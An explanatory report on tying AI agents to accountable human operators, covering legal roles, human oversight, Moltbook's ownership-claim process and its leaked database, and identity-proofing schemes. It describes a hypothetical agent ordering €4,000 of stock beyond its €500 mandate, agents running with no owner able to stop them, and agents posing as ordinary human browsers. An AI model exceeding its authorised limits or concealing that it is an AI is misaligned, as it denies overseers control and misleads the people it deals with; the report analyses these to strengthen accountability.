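# Linking AI agents to accountable human operators: claims, evidence of control and human oversight

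## What it means to link an agent to a responsible person

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools, accounts or other software, with little instruction along the way. People and companies use agents to write code, answer customers, buy goods, post online and contact strangers. Those who deal with an agent, such as a supplier who receives an odd order, often cannot tell who is responsible for what it did. Linking an agent to a responsible person means establishing, with some kind of proof, which person or organisation is accountable for it.

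Societies already link cars to drivers through number plates and vehicle registers, and banks have to know who their customers are. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) made an early case for doing the same with agents, which they call identity binding. It means authenticating an identity, then linking it to an agent, to one running copy of an agent, or to particular actions. An agent is not a legal entity, so a court or a trading partner needs a person or a corporation to turn to. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when, say, a lawsuit requires it, much as internet providers hand over subscriber details in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues also warn that people who lose their anonymity may face harassment or hesitate to blow the whistle, so identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

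Even where everyone agrees that an agent should be linked to a responsible person, "responsible" can mean that someone exists, gave permission, could have stopped the agent, or has to pay. In practice, these don't always apply to the same person, partly because one party rarely owns every part of an agent.

### The parts of an agent

The core of a present-day agent is a large language model, which on its own only takes in text and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the software around the model. One program, the harness, runs the model in a loop. The model plans a step, and the harness turns that output into an action, such as sending an email, then feeds the result back so the model can plan the next step. The harness may also pause for a person's approval. Further software,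 the scaffold, gives the model its tools, memory and access to outside services.

An agent also needs credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that let it into accounts, and a host, the machine on which the harness runs. Both matter when looking for a responsible person. Many copies can run from one design. Chan and colleagues use "agent instance" for a copy that runs for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. Knowing who designed an agent therefore does not tell us whose copy sent an email.

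*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses public information to document 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. The big model developers and the Chinese companies ran their own models, while most other makers built on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Nine of the 30 agents let the customer choose among model suppliers. With Breeze, an agent builder from the business-software company HubSpot, the customer fills in templates, HubSpot runs the surrounding software, and OpenAI supplies the model. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product, in which neither HubSpot nor the customer fully controls the other's contribution or can see into it. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software for its own ChatGPT Agent, but it too has limited control over outside tools. The index leaves out small and specialised agents. A hobbyist who runs an open model on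 a home computer may control every part of the agent except the outside services.

### The people behind one agent

Suppose a lamp shop subscribes to an assistant agent that a software firm built on a large AI company's model and sells under its own name. A cloud company hosts the agent. One of the shop's marketing employees started it, wrote its instructions, connected it to the shop's mailbox and gave it their own login at a wholesaler. The shop's manager, whose name is on the subscription, said the agent could reorder stock for up to €500 at a time. The head of customer service is assigned to monitor it, and the shop's technician holds the administrator password. Two months after the marketing employee leaves for another company, the agent orders €4,000 worth of lamps under that employee's login.

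| Role | Meaning | In the lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person or organisation that in fact runs the agent: sets its instructions, holds its accounts and can stop it | The shop, now through its technician |
| Owner of record | Whoever a platform or register lists as responsible, whether or not they run the agent | The manager |
| Provider | Under the EU AI Act, whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name | The software firm |
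| Deployer | Under the EU AI Act, whoever uses an AI system under their authority, except in personal non-professional activity | The shop |
| User | Anyone who gives the agent tasks or deals with it directly | The marketing employee at first; customers who write to it |
| Overseer | The natural person assigned to watch the system in use and intervene when needed | The head of customer service |

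Writers use these words differently. The EU AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, uses "operator" as an umbrella term for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. That is far too broad for a wholesaler who wants to reach whoever can stop the agent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for a firm that adapts a model to a particular purpose, and "user" for the party that the Act treats as the deployer. *Actors*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR, notes that "users" and "affected persons" are not actors within the meaning of the Act. This excludes the wholesaler, who is an affected person and has the most immediate reason to want a name.

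The Act assigns roles according to what a party does with the system. Under the working rules in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, an organisation that runs a system on other people is the deployer, for example, but an account that only publishes output someone else made is not. By those rules, the shop is the deployer, not the employee who clicked "start" on its behalf. The company behind the model is also a provider, of a general-purpose AI model. Article 3 does not separately define a company that only rents out the machine. It also excludes private hobbyists from the definition of deployer, although a hobbyist with an agent is clearly its operator. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that the parties along this chain already know different things about the system, and that agents increase those differences.

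### Six questions about one order

Suppose the wholesaler doubts the order and starts asking.

The agent has a human behind it, since a person set it up and a business pays for it. Some services may want to know only that, and Chan and colleagues note that a credential could reveal only that a real person is responsible for the agent. This protects privacy, but it doesn't tell the wholesaler whom to contact. Unless the credential also prevents reuse, one person could use it for a thousand agents that look independent.

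The wholesaler's records link the agent to the former employee, while the software firm's records link it to the manager. Both records are genuine, but neither names the technician who can now change the agent's instructions. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use the term "thin identity" for tying every action of an AI to some human principal, and they compare it with the checks that banks make on customers. They consider this a necessary first step, after which the law may or may not hold that human liable.

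Reid and colleagues define authorisation as ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The manager's mandate stopped at €500, so nobody authorised this order. The wholesaler could not see that, because a valid login does not show outsiders a spending limit. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Binding Agent ID* that a secret key proves only that someone has it, not who is operating the agent or which code is running.

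Control is the practical power to direct an agent, change its instructions and permissions, and stop it. The technician has all of this power, while others have only part of it. The cloud company can switch off the machine but has no right to rewrite the instructions, and the software firm can change the product for all its customers at once. Even an operator's control may be limited. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents they studied, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

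Oversight is a separate matter from both naming a responsible person and giving someone control. Reid and colleagues define it as keeping enough visibility over an agent's activity that the humans responsible for operations can interpret it and intervene. The head of customer service gets a summary every Friday, but the lamps shipped on Tuesday. The technician could have stopped the order but was not watching. The shop therefore has a named overseer and a person with control, but no effective oversight of purchases. Legal provisions such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, address this capacity to watch and intervene.

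A common remedy is to put a human in the loop, so that the agent cannot take certain actions until a person approves them. An approval step for orders above €500 would probably have caught the lamp order. How well this works depends on how carefully the person reviews each request. Arbel and colleagues observe that people can in principle review an agent's every step, but that in practice most software engineers let it finish and step in only if they dislike the result. Reed and colleagues see a similar danger when an AI system only recommends and a human decides, because the human may begin to rubber-stamp the recommendations.

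The shop is the most likely party to be legally answerable, but the law is unsettled. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an order binds the deployer if the agent is the deployer's instrument and acts within its scope. The shop can argue that the €500 limit put the order outside that scope, and the wholesaler can reply that nobody had mentioned a limit. The same work finds that no legal regime yet divides responsibility among the model provider, the software suppliers, the deployer and the human reviewer, and that no court has ruled on an agent's act as such. Without a settled rule, people tend to hold the owner responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) identifies other candidates for fault, including an outsider who asked the agent to do something, the developers who gave it broad access to a computer, and the company that trained the model. Reed and colleagues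 would keep the business that uses the agent as the main responsible party, while giving the others a share that reflects their knowledge, their control and their part in creating the risk.

Legal scholars also disagree about whether tracing an agent to a human is enough. Arbel and colleagues think it is not, because the human may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, or may have taken every reasonable care and still been unable to foresee what the agent would do. They want the law to act on agents as well, through an "algorithmic corporation" that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. Lin and colleagues argue that treating agents as the instruments of a person or organisation is the only practical option for now, because AI has no legal standing. Both approaches still require somebody to identify the humans behind an agent, since even an algorithmic corporation would have to disclose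 its human owners.

### Why agents make an old problem harder

Long before companies had agents, they had former employees whose passwords still worked and orders that nobody had approved. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend some familiar practices: give each role the narrowest permissions it needs, separate the power to start a payment from the power to approve it, and keep records. Agents differ from staff in a few ways that strain these practices.

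AI agents are easy to copy. One agent can start others, on models from several companies, and the copies may be gone before anyone investigates. Arbel and colleagues write that starting a new instance is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity. The number is a figure of speech, not a measurement, but it is hard to dispute that starting an instance is easier. This makes it easier to carry out a Sybil attack, in which one party registers many identities to pose as many independent participants. Copying also means that a single design flaw can recur in every copy. Anyone who makes or uses agents runs some risk of liability, so Arbel and colleagues expect even careful people to prefer, other things being equal, that their agents' actions be hard to trace back to them.

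Agents also act so quickly that a failure can spread through connected systems before a person can step in. Reid and colleagues warn that review procedures designed for human pace will become overloaded. Identifying the responsible person the next morning may be soon enough to arrange a refund but too late to stop the loss.

An agent can keep running after the person who started it has left. Several of the business agents in Staufer and colleagues' index start work whenever an email arrives or a database entry changes, with no person involved at that moment. In the lamp shop, the mailbox kept triggering the agent long after the employee had left. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) fear agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to hit the kill switch. Their comments are evidence that people who manage these systems worry about this, but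 they don't establish how often it happens.

Finally, agents often use a person's own login. Chan and colleagues note that a service that requires a login will by default attribute the agent's actions to the user, and that some services identify users only by a pseudonym. The lamp wholesaler saw a familiar customer placing a large order and had no reason to ask about an agent. Product design can also make agents harder to recognize. Of the 30 agents in the index, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, and six imitated an ordinary person's browser when visiting websites.

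A company can solve much of this problem internally with existing tools. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a project at the US standards agency NIST to help access systems tell agents from humans and link particular users to the agents that act for them. The first phase covers agents within enterprises, where an organisation can see and control more, and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Strangers meet those external agents on the open internet, where the link often starts with someone claiming an agent as their own, as people do on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

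## How a person claims an agent on a platform

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post and people may only watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026, according to The Independent's *Security concerns and skepticism are bursting the bubble of Moltbook*. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, free software that puts an assistant on the user's own computer and connects it to their files and messaging apps. The homepage showed 32,912 agents on 30 January and 1.5 million within days. The site became famous for posts about machine consciousness and a crustacean religion, and Meta bought it in March.

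Moltbook also asks a human to claim each agent by declaring it theirs and offering some proof. The procedure is short enough to trace each secret as it passes from one party to the next.

### From registration to a claimed account

A person starts by sending their agent a link to a text file on Moltbook's site. Willison (2026) explained during launch week, in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, that the file contains commands for opening an account and posting. It also instructs the agent to return every few hours and follow whatever instructions a second file contains at that time. The agent registers with one call to Moltbook's API, the interface through which programs send requests to the site. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) note in *Form Without Function* that this call is unauthenticated, meaning the caller doesn't log in or prove anything.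 A person could therefore make the same call with a few lines of script.

Moltbook then returns an API key, a claim link and a verification code. According to Hashgraph Online's *Moltbook Registration*, a guide for developers who register agents through that company's service, the agent attaches the key to its later requests, and the link and code are for a human owner. Until somebody completes the claim, the agent stays pending and Moltbook rejects its requests with the message "Agent not yet claimed".

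The agent passes the link to its human, who opens it, confirms an email address and posts the code from an account on X (formerly Twitter). Moltbook then marks the agent as claimed. The homepage in launch week mentioned only the X post, but Zerhoudi and colleagues, who collected data until 9 March, also describe the email step.

| Item | Who has it | What using it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Registration call | Anyone, since it needs no secret | Some program or person contacted Moltbook |
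| API key | The agent's software, anyone who can read its files, and Moltbook | The sender has the key |
| Claim link | The agent, Moltbook, and anyone who receives or copies the link | The visitor got hold of the link |
| Email address | Whoever can read the mailbox | The claimant can receive mail there |
| Verification code | The agent, Moltbook and the claimant; after the X post, everyone | Whoever posted it had seen the code |
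| X login | Whoever can get into the X account | The claimant could post from that account |

The last part of this process, which developers call the human step, does not require a human. People give OpenClaw agents access to their mailboxes and browsers, and an agent with that access could probably open its own link, confirm the email and publish the post.

### What a completed claim proves

A completed claim shows that someone with the claim link could post from a particular X account at the time. The email step also shows that they could read a particular mailbox. Anyone with a complaint about the agent therefore has an X account to write to, and Moltbook has an email address.

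It does not show who that someone is. X accounts can be pseudonymous, and so can mailboxes.

The claim also doesn't show that the claimant runs the agent. Suppose the lamp shop's marketing employee had sent the shop's agent to Moltbook and claimed it from a personal X account. Once the employee leaves, Moltbook's record is out of date, just as the wholesaler's was. The record would be wrong from the start if the employee had forwarded the link to a friend, who posted the code as a favour without ever seeing the agent. In both cases the recorded owner is not the operator, and Moltbook has no way to detect this.

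Hashgraph Online's service acts as an intermediary when it registers an agent for a customer. It receives the key, the link and the code, and passes them on. The company states that it doesn't store them in its registry index, but it briefly holds everything needed to post as the agent or to let someone else claim it.

The claim also doesn't reliably show who wrote or directed the account's later posts. Moltbook checks that a request carries the right key, and anyone who has the key can send any text. Even if the key has never leaked, the operator may have typed the post or told the agent exactly what to write. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research organisation, told The Independent that the site probably held a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on a topic a human had chosen.

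Other services nevertheless rely on the claim. Hashgraph Online's directory can include an agent's Moltbook karma, its score from other agents' votes, in a trust score. It can also look up the owner's X handle in a separate reputation service called Ethos. If the wrong person claimed the agent, the agent gets credit for that person's reputation. Hashgraph Online itself defines a Moltbook claim more cautiously, as meaning that "this agent handle is claimed on Moltbook".

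Proving control of a web domain works in a similar way but gives stronger evidence. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for website addresses, gives the applicant a new random string to place in the domain's settings or at a set address on the website. Only someone who can change the domain or the site can do that, so placing the string shows control of what is being claimed. Moltbook's claimants post their code on X, which they can do without any control over the agent.

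For a closer equivalent, Moltbook could show a new code to whoever opened the claim link and wait for the agent to post it. A friend doing the operator a favour could still pass the code along, so this would not prove control either, but a claimant with no connection to the operator would fail. Website certificates also expire, which forces the holder to prove control again. A repeat check of that kind would have caught the lamp shop's departed employee. Neither method establishes the legal identity of the person who passes it.

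### What the open database revealed

All of this assumes that no one else learns the secrets. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found a key to the site's database in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key can be harmless if the database limits which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook's database had no such limits, so anyone who copied the key could read and change all of it. Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

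Each agent's record contained its API key, claim token and verification code in readable form. With the API keys, an outsider could post and send messages as any agent on the site, including the most popular ones. The claim tokens were potentially as damaging, because an outsider who read a pending agent's token and code could presumably have claimed that agent. Wiz does not report that anyone did. Its researchers changed one post as a test and confirmed that they could alter other people's posts. The database key allowed writing to all tables, so an intruder might also have been able to alter the ownership records.

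Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook fixed the last vulnerability a little over three hours later. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same flaw, so Wiz was not the only party to get in. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site then went offline for about 44 hours and came back on 3 February with every agent's key reset.

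The reset made stolen keys useless, but it did not show who had written the earlier posts. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, describes the key as effectively the agent's proof of identity and notes that an account might have been a genuine agent, a hijacked one, a script or a person. An owner whose agent really did post a scam that week can therefore blame the leak, just as an innocent owner can, and the platform would struggle to disprove it.

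### How many owners, and what kind

The database also listed about 17,000 human owners for roughly 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 agents per owner. Wiz found no limit on the rate of registration, so a simple loop could have registered millions more. It concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

The missing limit is a serious flaw, but the average of 88 agents per owner is probably misleading. Agents can register without being claimed, so the 1.5 million may include many empty registrations. In two weeks of posts and comments, Li found 55,932 agents that had written something and 18,651 owner accounts. If both counts cover the same agents, that is about three active agents per owner. Later figures also suggest that many registered agents are unclaimed or inactive. According to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), Moltbook listed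 2.92 million registered agents in October, of which only 214,000, or 7.3%, had a verified link to a human. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents across more than four million posts.

Some people did run large groups of agents, which can be innocent. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents on a single server for an experiment. But it seems unlikely that the typical owner had close to 88. It is safer to conclude that one could infer almost nothing about the number of independent participants from the number of registered agents, which is the condition a Sybil attack requires.

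Even "17,000 humans" is generous, because the database held accounts and one person can have several. Li looked at what kind of X accounts they were:

| Type of owner account | Number | Share of 18,651 |
|---|---|---|
| No followers | 5,765 | 30.9% |
| Handle of five letters and eight digits | 1,247 | 6.7% |
| 1–9 followers | 3,827 | 20.5% |
| 10–99 followers | 4,276 | 22.9% |
| 100–999 followers | 2,489 | 13.3% |
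| 1,000 or more followers | 1,047 | 5.6% |

More than half of the owner accounts had fewer than ten followers. Li calls the accounts with no followers "burner" accounts, which suggests that people made them for Moltbook and would readily abandon them. A follower count can't establish that, since someone who has read X for years without posting may also have no followers. The handles made up of letters and digits are typical of automatic account creation, but they are only a hint about any one owner.

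The motive hardly matters to someone trying to trace an agent. If the handle has no followers and no history, they have nothing to follow up and would have to ask X who is behind it. An account that an engineer has used for ten years under their own name leads to colleagues and an employer, and its owner has something to lose. Moltbook accepts the two accounts as equally good proof.

Owner accounts that are easy to create also weaken any limit on what agents may do. From 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments on their first day. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0, so the cap worked on individual agents. But because it applied to each agent separately, someone with a hundred agents still had a hundred allowances. A cap per owner would be harder to get around, provided that opening a second owner account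 required more than a new mailbox and a new X handle.

### Proving that the poster is an AI

Moltbook advertised itself as a site for AI agents only, but Wiz found no mechanism to verify that a supposed agent was an AI and not a person with a script. The site now uses what Exame calls a reverse captcha, which asks visitors to show that they are machines.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that a maths puzzle first appeared in them on 25 February. The sender has to solve it before a new post becomes publicly visible. Some posts had "verified" status before that date, so Moltbook may have run some kind of check earlier.

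The captcha is weak evidence even that an AI wrote the post, which is what it is meant to test. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) notes that a person can solve the captcha by hand or give it to a language model, and then send any text through the API. A correct answer therefore shows only that something capable of solving it was involved in sending the post.

Even a perfect puzzle would show only that a machine sent the post. The claim is meant to establish which account is behind that machine. A spammer could claim a fully automated agent with a throwaway X account, and the agent would pass every puzzle. A well-known engineer who typed a post by hand would fail, but would be less of a problem for accountability because everyone would know whom to complain to.

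The word "verified" makes the two checks easy to confuse. On a post, it refers to the puzzle. When Wilson and colleagues wrote in May that Moltbook hosted over 200,000 "human-verified" agents, they meant agents linked to a human. Neither check establishes who is responsible for the content, though a reader who sees either label might reasonably assume that someone had checked this.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the puzzle worked in the sense that it held posts back, but failed to reduce spam. They compared the weeks before and after 25 February and found that posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, while the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%.

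That conclusion is uncertain because Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other agents in the same update, which may have caused part of the surge. The share of verified posts also fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, with most of the rest left pending. Those shares imply that verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, so the puzzle may have kept many of the additional posts out of public view. The overall spam rate doesn't measure how much spam was among the verified posts.

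### Moltbook under Meta

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed price. Fortune (2026) reported that it also hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr. The link between agents and people was part of the attraction. In a post obtained by Axios and quoted by The Decoder, Meta's Vishal Shah described a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". In The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, a Meta spokesperson praised the founders' "always-on directory" for connecting agents.

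Moltbook linked agents to an X account and an email address, and "tethered" is a strong word for that link. Six weeks earlier, anyone who looked could access the tokens used to create it.

Moltbook replaced its terms of service within days of the purchase. Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook* describes the old version as five simple rules that leaned towards holding the agents liable. The new terms state in capital letters that AI agents have no legal eligibility to use the service, and that users are "solely responsible" for what their agents do or fail to do. Users must be at least 13 or have a parent's consent. According to Metro Libre's *Moltbook actualiza sus condiciones para responsabilizar a los usuarios de las acciones*, users are responsible regardless of how much they control or supervise their agents, and regardless of what they intended or knew.

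Control and responsibility are often separate, as they were with the lamp order, and these terms hold the owner responsible whether or not they control the agent. An owner can no longer avoid responsibility to Moltbook by saying that the agent acted on its own or that they had stopped paying attention to it. This is convenient for a platform that cannot see who wrote a post, but harsher on someone who claimed an agent as a favour or has left the company that runs it, since they may be answerable to Moltbook for an agent they cannot stop.

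The terms make "you" responsible, but agreeing to them doesn't identify you to Moltbook. Financial Express noted that after Meta bought Moltbook, people still signed up through X rather than through Meta's own accounts, some of which carry years of personal history. In October, Exame described the same sequence as before, in which the agent gets a key and a claim link, then the human confirms an email address and posts a code on X. By these accounts, Meta's purchase changed the terms owners agree to but not much about how they prove ownership.

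A better check could start with the most active accounts rather than all 214,000 linked agents. Exame also analysed a sample of posts and found that ten accounts wrote 52% of those from June to September, compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts during the site's viral phase. If the sample is representative, identifying who is behind ten accounts would link about half of the posts on Moltbook to a known person.

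## Checking who the claimant is

Moltbook's email and X checks don't include identity proofing. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), part of the US standard SP 800-63-4, define this as tying someone who uses an online service to a real-life person with some degree of assurance. NIST's examples of where this matters include making financial transactions and changing how much water a dam releases.

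An identity-checking service first collects documents and personal details to work out which person the applicant claims to be. It then checks that the documents are genuine and the details are correct. Finally, it checks that the documents belong to the applicant, because a thief can present a genuine passport.

### The three assurance levels

NIST defines three identity assurance levels, or IALs, above a baseline of no proofing at all. They rest on a ranking of evidence. In NIST's examples, a bank or phone account is "fair" evidence and a plastic driving licence is "strong". A passport, a digital driving licence or the identity credential in the EU's digital wallet is "superior", and software can check the issuer's digital signature on it. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* combine these as follows:

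| Level | Evidence | How the service ties it to the applicant | Attacks it should limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proofing | None | No check | None |
| IAL1 | One piece; fair evidence must carry a photo or other biometric, or allow a digital check | For example, a code sent to a known address, a login to a related account, or a face comparison | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities, use of leaked personal data |
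| IAL2 | One fair and one strong, or two strong, or one superior | Stricter versions of these checks, usually on every piece of evidence | Also basic forgery, stolen documents and simple trickery |
| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | A trained employee attends the session, and the service keeps a biometric sample | Also advanced forgery and trickery, and later denial |

All three levels also require a government identifier, such as a tax number.

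IAL2 and IAL3 accept the same documents, but IAL3 also requires an employee to attend, in person or through a supervised kiosk, and a face, fingerprint or other biometric sample to be stored. An employee in the same room must also look for putty or glue on the body part being scanned. The stored sample makes it hard for someone to claim later that somebody else enrolled. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) lists owners who deny responsibility among the threats to agent identity systems. The sample would settle only part of such a denial, because it doesn't show who was running the agent on the day of the order.

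At NIST's Identity Assurance Level 2 (IAL2), a service may mail a code to the applicant's home after confirming the address with an authoritative source. This check works quite well against automated claims, and NIST considers it a reasonable deterrent to high-volume attacks, though relatives can intercept the letter.

The guidelines cover only natural persons, so they include no method for checking the lamp shop itself. They also don't establish whether a person runs the agent they claim or what they authorised it to do, so somebody who has passed IAL3 can still claim an agent that a friend runs.

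### What each proof costs and how people get around it

Verifying a bank or phone account takes the least effort from the claimant. The service sends a few cents to the account and asks for the exact amount, or texts a code to the phone. A correct answer shows that the claimant can use the account. A bank has presumably identified its account holder, so an investigator can go to it for a name. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, point out that people can easily get several phone numbers, and that virtual cards have weakened card checks. People also buy accounts. One estimate cited in the paper puts the underground market in account registration at between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022, but the range is too wide to show much more than that the market exists.

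A digital wallet holds credentials that a government or bank has signed. In a November 2026 webinar covered in Biometric Update's *Indicio*, the identity company Indicio argued for tying agents to these credentials. A customer would use, say, a digital copy of their passport to authorise an agent, which would present that proof with its own key whenever it acted. An airline could then check whose agent it was dealing with. Indicio sells this technology, which is a reason to discount somewhat its view that the alternatives all fall short, but its complaint about shared logins fits the lamp wholesaler's problem well. The main difficulty for the claimant is having the right document in the first place. Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Faking the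 issuer's signature is impractical, so a cheat is more likely to use somebody else's wallet with that person's help.

Biometric binding links an agent to a person's physical features. Biometric Update's *VeryAI leverages palm biometrics to bind AI agents to users* describes a system in which the user scans the agent's code, reviews what the agent may do, and scans their palm to confirm. A partner site can ask for another palm scan before a payment. VeryAI claims this creates "an unbreakable chain of accountability". A scan is good evidence that a particular person was present and agreed to the request, but not that they run the agent or that nobody was paying them. Lin and colleagues designed a prototype that keeps checking the operator against a stored biometric and gives outsiders a proof that the check took place. The repeated checks would catch an agent that changed hands after enrolment.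 However, claimants must hand over a biometric they can't replace if it leaks, and repeated scans are awkward for an agent that is supposed to work unattended.

A service can't identify a company by scanning a palm, so it has to look the company up. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a national identity system for agents in China, which they helped build. The system checks companies against the state's business register. Company details are largely public, so anyone could copy the lamp shop's registration number into a form. The service must also check that the person filling in the form is authorised to act for the shop.

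A legal entity identifier (LEI), the 20-character code that companies use in financial reporting, is also public, so it has the same weakness. A newer version, the verifiable LEI, adds digital signatures, which let a company prove that the code is its own and issue credentials to named people for their roles. Registration and renewal cost money, and a determined fraudster can set up a shell company with a figurehead director. According to Biometric Update, the World Bank and the UN's telecoms agency, the ITU, recently found that methods for proving an agent represents a company still need work.

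Fronts are a problem for all of these proofs. He and colleagues call them "straw principals", meaning real people who have been paid or coerced, or whose identity has been stolen. They note that every real-name scheme has produced a market in verified accounts, and they expect theirs to do the same. Because their system checks each person only once, a single front could register any number of agents. NIST requires the employees who attend proofing sessions to learn the signs of coercion, which may help them spot a coerced applicant but probably won't help with a willing one. Still, a front is more useful to an investigator than a throwaway X account, since a real person can at least say who paid them.

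### Proving that a unique person exists

A service may not need the owner's name. To cap posts per owner, Moltbook would only need a reliable way to tell that a hundred agents belong to the same person.

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which show that the holder is a real person and reveal nothing else. An issuer gives each person at most one, after a check that usually relies on something offline, such as a passport or an in-person visit. The holder uses a different pseudonym at each service. The service can tell whether someone has already used the credential to open an account there, but neither the service nor the issuer can trace what the holder does elsewhere, even if they pool their records. The check doesn't have to involve biometrics, and a government could issue a credential to everyone with a tax number.

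Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist, so that no single one controls who gets a credential. A service that accepted five issuers could therefore have up to five accounts per person, which is still far fewer than a hundred. Credential lending is harder to deal with. If one credential can verify unlimited accounts, they expect "authentication farms", in which people pass the check and hand the account to a bot. With a limit on each credential, an attacker has to recruit another person for every few agents, which costs more than getting another mailbox.

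World, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, applied the idea to agents in March 2026 with a developer toolkit called AgentKit. The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents* explains that users register their agents with a World ID, which for the highest tier requires an iris scan on the company's own device. Websites that support the system then get a signal that a distinct human has authorised the agent. World gave the example of Moltbook, where it said a few people had used large numbers of agents to promote particular crypto tokens, as quoted in Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*.

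World ID seems to work for counting people rather than agents. *What is AgentKit?*, a help page from the search company Exa, states that two agents with the same World ID share one free-trial allowance. In a demonstration described in Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*, World offered 500 hats, one per verified human, and having more agents did not entitle anyone to a second hat. This was an easy test, because hardly anyone would recruit strangers to get another hat.

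Exa and Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, also let an agent without the proof pay instead. A valid proof gets the agent free use at Exa and a better browser at Browserbase, but someone with money can run as many agents as they like. The proof limits how many agents a person can run only where a service refuses agents without it.

It also does little for a victim. The company's chief product officer compared AgentKit to delegating power of attorney, but a World ID conceals the person delegating, whom a power of attorney would name. Suppose a stranger's agent with a World ID takes delivery of €4,000 of lamps and never pays. The wholesaler can refuse to deal with that person's agents again, which deters only people who expect to come back, but it has nobody to sue. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a personhood credential alone does not solve this.

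### The dispute over anonymity

He et al. argue that agents should be traceable so that people they harm can seek legal remedies. Even if people can monitor everything an anonymous agent does, warn others about it and block most of the harm it might cause, anyone it still harms has no one to sue. Businesses may also block agents if they cannot tell whose they are. Biometric Update reports that United Airlines said in November it would block unauthorised third-party agents, after problems that included unintended purchases. Delta lets agents book through customers' own accounts and holds those customers responsible.

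People who criticise a government often need anonymity, and Adler and colleagues warn that fear of exposure may silence them even when a credential protects them. A hostile government could also deny credentials to dissidents. Making the scheme voluntary only partly helps, because unverified agents would start to look suspicious. Adler and colleagues present this as a benefit, since owners with nothing to hide would want to verify. But refugees who can't verify because they lack papers would come under the same suspicion as fraudsters.

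Biometric schemes also raise the worry that one organisation could control access to much of daily life. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reported in October that World had extended its tools to banking. If banks came to require them, people who declined an iris scan could lose access to banking services.

Much of this dispute is about who gets to learn the operator's name, and some designs keep it from almost everyone. In the Chinese system, a person proves their identity, partly through a face check, to a service of the Ministry of Public Security. The service passes a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a separate government body, which links the number to the person's agents. Each agent can then prove to a website that a verified person is behind it. To trace an agent, a legal authority must compel the Center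 to hand over the number, then compel the ministry to turn the number into a name. No business can link an agent to a name, and neither government body can do so alone.

This is almost the reverse of a personhood credential. The authorities can find the owner, but a website cannot tell whether two agents belong to the same person, so an owner whose agent is banned can return with another unless the authorities revoke their credentials. A system could probably support both tracing and bans by giving each person one pseudonym per website and keeping their name in escrow, but it would lose the untraceability that Adler and colleagues insist on.

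He and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their design. Both agencies belong to one state, and only rules prevent an improper trace. Nobody tells the person that they have been traced, and no overseer can currently combine the two agencies' logs to look for abuse. The paper also gives the critics' summary of the design, "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". He and colleagues concede that a cryptographic version, in which several key-holders must cooperate to trace an agent, would resist abuse better. But the key-holders might be unavailable when a court has good reason to request a trace, and in practice the state would still appoint them. The EU's wallet lets users refuse to disclose their identity, so it gives victims no built-in way to identify them.

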